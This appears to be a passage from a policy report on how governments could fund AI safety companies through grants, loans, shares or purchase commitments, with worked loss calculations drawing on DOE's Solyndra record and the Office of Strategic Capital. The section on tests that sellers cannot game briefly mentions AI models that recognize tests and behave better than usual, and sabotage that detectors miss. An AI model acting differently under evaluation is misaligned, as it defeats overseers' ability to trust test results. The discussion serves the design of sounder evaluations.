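The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital first offered loans of $10 million to $150 million for facilities and equipment. Companies asked for $8.9 billion, but only $984 million was available. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital* (2026) says that borrowers must work in one of 34 fields of technology, such as advanced manufacturing or quantum sensing. The office also lends to investment funds, which could pass the money on to an AI security company if the company's work fell within one of those fields.

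By May 2026 the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital had provided $1.25 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026). That total includes conditional commitments, so borrowers had received less. The office is moving toward much larger deals. Its director, David Lorch, said it mainly wants to lend $1 billion to $5 billion at a time (Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*).

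The Office of Strategic Capital seems to prioritize critical minerals. In June it conditionally committed to lend $500 million to Phoenix Tailings, which processes rare earth elements (U.S. Department of War, *Office of Strategic Capital Signs $500 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*, 2026). In August it invited applications from funds that lend to minerals companies (Mintz, *Office of Strategic Capital Opens Application Window*, 2026).

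| Program | Support | Money available | Known results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Grants | £27 million | About 60 projects |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund (UK) | Funding for research and prototypes | £11 million | No awards listed by July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI (UK) | Shares | More than £600 million | Amounts secret |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme (UK) | Contracts | Up to £100 million | First competitions opened in August 2026 |
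| AI chip commitment (UK) | Promise to buy | £150 million | No figure |
| Office of Strategic Capital (US) | Loans and guarantees | More than $210 billion in lending authority | $1.25 billion provided or conditionally committed by May 2026 |

Both governments lend to some technology companies, but neither designed these loans for AI safety. A research company that rents its computers and spends most of its money on salaries would have little use for an equipment loan.

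### The "backstop" for OpenAI's data centers

The best-known argument about federal guarantees for AI concerned data centers. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". According to Storyboard18, she said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let OpenAI take on more debt for each dollar of its own money.

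Friar soon withdrew the remark, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her word choice had "muddied the point". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one company failed, others would take its place (Tangermann's *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Other officials said the next day that the idea was not being considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

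Sam Altman also denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had recently asked the government to make data centers eligible for federal manufacturing incentives. The two positions are compatible because a tax incentive is not a guarantee, but tax incentives and guarantees both move some of a project's cost onto taxpayers.

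The denials did not satisfy Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. On November 18 she wrote to the White House to ask about any plans to support AI companies with public money. Her letter said that OpenAI had been pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she compared this to earlier cases in which companies borrowed too much and then demanded a bailout to save the economy.

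In January 2026 Warren called loan guarantees important tools for supporting critical industries, but said taxpayers should not "shoulder the risks while enriching company executives and investors" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). Mazzucato had made much the same complaint about DOE's loan to Tesla.

Warren's warning about saving the economy recalls the bank rescues of 2008. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) rejected that comparison, arguing that no technology company is "too big to fail". Solyndra is a closer precedent for what Friar described, because the government would have promised in advance to cover a young company's debts instead of rescuing it later.

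### Why a data center loan is not a safety loan

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion. Banks will lend 60 percent of the cost without a federal guarantee and 80 percent with one, so the guarantee cuts the owners' contribution from $4 billion to $2 billion. If the owners go bankrupt and the data center sells for $5 billion, the losses, ignoring interest, are:

| Who loses | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
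| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Banks | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Taxpayers | Nothing | $3 billion |

The total loss is $5 billion with or without the guarantee, but the guarantee moves $3 billion of it to the public. In return the public gets more computing power, which OpenAI's customers already pay for, and perhaps a more competitive AI industry, but it doesn't get safer AI.

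Instead of lending $10 billion for data centers, the government could lend $20 million each to 500 AI safety companies, which is far more than the field could use. The case for public money is stronger for safety companies, because much of the benefit of their work goes to people who will never be their customers. But a safety research company is worse collateral than a data center, because it consists mostly of people, who can leave. Another company can take over a data center's building, power connection and chips, although the chips lose value quickly.

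Government loans already help data centers indirectly by financing electricity infrastructure. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment of up to $2.8 billion for a power line in Wyoming. The department wanted to make electricity cheaper and more reliable, and the line would also serve customers other than data centers. Those customers could still use the power if an AI developer failed, so this kind of loan depends less on a single company than the guarantee Friar described does.

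### Two $20 million loans

The difference between lending for research and lending for equipment shows up clearly in a made-up example. Suppose a government lends $20 million to a company that studies how AI models deceive their overseers. The company has a 70 percent chance of defaulting, and after a default the government recovers 5 percent of the loan. Ignoring interest and discounting, the expected loss is

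$20 million × 0.70 × (1 − 0.05) = $13.3 million.

Another $20 million goes to a company that makes secure hardware for AI data centers. It has signed customers and uses standard equipment that other manufacturers would buy. Its chance of default is 15 percent, and the government recovers 60 percent after a default. The expected loss is

$20 million × 0.15 × (1 − 0.60) = $1.2 million.

The research loan is close to a grant. To break even on many such loans of $20 million each, the government would have to charge each surviving borrower about $44 million extra ($13.3 million ÷ 0.30). A hardware company would owe an extra $1.4 million.

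A loan still lets the government provide more funding for the same expected cost, since $13.3 million in grants pays for only $13.3 million of research. But a loan pushes the company toward work that earns enough to repay it. A study showing that a popular safety method does not work could be very valuable to the public but earn the company no revenue.

The assumptions about the hardware company are optimistic by the standards of DOE's record. Five of the eight borrowers that drew loans without long-term sales contracts defaulted, and DOE expected to recover about 5 percent of what Solyndra had drawn. With those figures, the expected loss on the hardware loan would be

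$20 million × 0.625 × 0.95 = $11.9 million,

almost as much as on the research loan. Eight borrowers are too few to give a reliable default rate, and Solyndra's tubes needed unusual machinery. But the comparison shows that hardware is a good use of loans only if customers have really committed themselves and somebody else would want the equipment.

### Comparing the four kinds of support

| | Who bears the loss | Who shares the gain | What officials must measure | How failure looks to the public |
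| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Taxpayers lose what they paid | The company and users of the research | Quality of the proposal and the work | A project that found little, which few people notice |
| Shares | Taxpayers and other shareholders | Taxpayers, in proportion to their stake | Value of the company | A bad investment, which a large success may offset |
| Loan | Shareholders first, then taxpayers | Mostly shareholders | Chance of repayment and value of the collateral | A default with a date, a company name and a sum of money |
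| Purchase commitment | The company and its investors, unless the government buys something useless | The company and its investors | Whether the product meets the standard | No purchase, or a public agency with a product that does not work |

Owning shares would give the government part of a company's gains, which DOE missed with Tesla. Suppose the government buys 20 percent of the research company for $20 million, and the company has the same 30 percent chance of surviving. To break even on average, the government's stake must be worth about $67 million if the company survives, so the whole company must be worth about $333 million. It would actually have to be worth more, because later funding rounds would shrink the government's stake. F5 is paying more than $333 million for Zenity but paid much less for CalypsoAI.

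Public ownership also creates conflicts. The Congressional Research Service says that letting the Office of Strategic Capital buy shares could lead to political influence over companies, favoritism toward those the government partly owns, and high financial risk. If the government owned part of an AI evaluation company, it would profit from selling tests that its own regulators might rely on, and rival evaluators might doubt that they were competing on equal terms.

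A purchase commitment shifts development risk to private investors. Suppose a safety product costs $20 million to develop and has a 30 percent chance of working. To break even, investors need a promised profit of at least $20 million ÷ 0.30, or about $67 million. The government's expected payment is then 0.30 × $67 million, or about $20 million, the same as a grant that covered development. In practice, the government would have to promise more, because investors want a return for taking the risk.

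With a purchase commitment, officials do not have to guess which company will succeed. It also comes closer than the other three options to what van den Heuvel and Popp recommended for clean energy, since it creates demand. But a startup needs money for salaries before the government buys anything, so it has to persuade investors that its product will qualify and that the government will still want it in several years. The advance payments in Britain's procurement scheme ease the cash shortage but return some of the risk to taxpayers.

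### Tests that sellers cannot game

The standard for a chip can be simple, because engineers can give new and existing chips the same work and compare their speed and electricity use. AI safety products are harder for a buyer to judge, because they have to work against attacks and failures that may not resemble the ones in the test.

Suppose the government promises a $100 million profit for software that detects deceptive AI agents. An honest company spends $20 million and has a 30 percent chance of making something that works and passes the test. Its expected profit is

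0.30 × $100 million − $20 million = $10 million.

A dishonest company spends $2 million on adjusting a useless product to the test. If it has a chance p of passing, its expected profit is

p × $100 million − $2 million.

Cheating is more profitable than honest work whenever p, the chance that a useless product passes the test, is above 12 percent. Even a test with a p of 5 percent could fail to prevent cheating, because a seller who can make five independent attempts at little extra cost has a 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent, chance of passing at least once.

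Even if the seller is honest, its engineers will first fix the examples they see their software miss, and the score will rise faster than the protection. Publishing the test cases makes this worse. The buyer could keep the cases secret, limit the number of attempts, and pay outside experts for every failure they find. It could also hold back part of the price until the product has worked for a year with real customers.

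None of this fully solves the problem for deceptive AI models. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which is why Apollo was less confident in its results for Gemini 4 Argon. Serious attempts at sabotage may also be so rare that none appear in a year of normal use. A company could therefore receive the final payment for a detector that passes every test but misses the first serious attempt.

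In Britain's agent competition, officials and independent technical experts choose among proposals and the government then tries out the winners, so there is no fixed pass mark. This is sensible while nobody agrees on a standard, but it gives investors less assurance because they cannot know in advance what the experts will prefer. Secure hardware suits a binding commitment better. A government could pay several teams to try to break into a chip or fake its location, and refuse to buy it if any of them succeeded within an agreed time and budget.

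### Checking a borrower's sales contracts

If a government lends to AI safety companies, DOE's experience suggests that it should check with their customers first. Solyndra claimed $2.2 billion of contracts while its customers were already paying less than the contract price. Before a loan closes, an independent examiner could ask each customer what it had bought, what it had paid and whether it could cancel, then repeat the questions before each later payment. Many AI safety companies have only a few large customers, so these checks need not add much to the 660 days that a DOE loan typically took.

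Contracts are also weaker security for a loan when an evaluator has few customers. If one AI developer provides half of an evaluator's sales, even a genuine contract can end when the developer decides to do its own testing. The developer may also refuse to discuss the contract, because doing so could reveal what the evaluator found or which unreleased models it tested.

DOE's consultant on Solyndra missed the significance of a canceled order, so hiring an outside examiner is not enough. The examiner would also need to see every contract amendment and invoice, and should report to people whose job is to limit losses. A startup without sales would fail this check however good its research was, which is a reason to offer it a grant rather than relax the check.

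### Paying by milestone

The AI Security Institute normally pays its grants monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on agreed milestones. A lender could do something similar. Suppose the $20 million research loan comes in four installments, and half of the companies that are going to default miss a milestone after drawing $10 million. The expected loss is then

0.35 × $10 million × 0.95 + 0.35 × $20 million × 0.95 = $10 million,

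compared with $13.3 million if every company draws the whole loan. Abound shows that this can work, since it drew only about $70 million of its $400 million.

Payment in arrears is hard on small companies, which have to pay their staff before the money arrives, so the institute sometimes makes an exception and pays in advance. Research milestones are also easy to choose badly. A company that must report a result every three months will promise results it already expects. And because a failed experiment may be good science, officials would have to judge whether the company had done the work properly, which requires experts whom governments struggle to hire.

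Milestones are also harder to enforce when an unfinished project is worth very little, as with Solyndra's second factory. This is less of a problem for research and software, because half of a research program can still produce useful papers and tools. It is most serious for the hardware companies that are otherwise the better borrowers, so their milestones should come before construction starts as well as during it.

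### Rules for stopping

Before paying anything, a lender could write down the conditions that would end its support, such as sales below half of the forecast for two quarters in a row, less than three months' cash, or an independent test finding that the product did not work. Such rules would protect officials from the temptation to rescue a failing company to postpone a scandal. An AI safety program might also stop paying a company that had moved most of its staff to making models more capable.

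Fixed rules will sometimes end a loan that would have turned out well. Beacon Power's plant resumed payments after DOE restructured its loan, and DOE might have recovered less under a rule requiring immediate liquidation. Companies will also manage their figures to stay just above the limits, for example by giving discounts near the end of a quarter. Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work at a company like Goodfire.

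The most serious difficulty is that officials might not follow the rules. The legal ban on subordination did not stop DOE from subordinating Solyndra's loan. A better rule might allow exceptions but require a separate agency to approve each one and publish its reasons. This would slow a rescue when a company had only weeks of cash left, but it would have forced DOE to settle its disagreement with the Treasury before the investors lent their $75 million.

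### A stated loss budget

Suppose a government makes 20 of the hardware loans, for a total of $400 million, and expects three to default at a loss of $8 million each. If defaults are independent, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one borrower will fail. The government should announce a loss budget of $24 million before it makes the first loan, so that the program's managers can truthfully say after the first bankruptcy that they had planned for it.

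They would also need to explain that losses could be much higher. Even if defaults are independent, there is about a 7 percent chance of six or more, which would cost at least $48 million.

The Office of Strategic Capital already works within a limit of this kind. For fiscal year 2026 Congress gave it $97.8 million to cover the cost of up to $4.4 billion of loans and guarantees, or 2.2 percent of their value. At the 6 percent cost of the hardware company in the example, the same money would support only $1.6 billion of loans. At the research company's 66.5 percent, that falls to $147 million, enough for seven loans of $20 million.

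A loss budget may have little effect on the political reaction to losses. DOE's credit subsidy cost was such a budget, but Solyndra still became a campaign issue. A budget could also make lending worse, because officials might approve weak borrowers while there was money left for losses, or choose only safe ones so that they never had to use it.

Publishing the results regularly would at least make either habit easier to see. The Office of Strategic Capital must report to the armed services committees every year on its lending, but the law does not require the report to be public. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider a public database of the office's loans. For AI safety companies, such a database could list what each borrower promised to build, whether independent tests showed that the product worked, and how much the borrower still owed.
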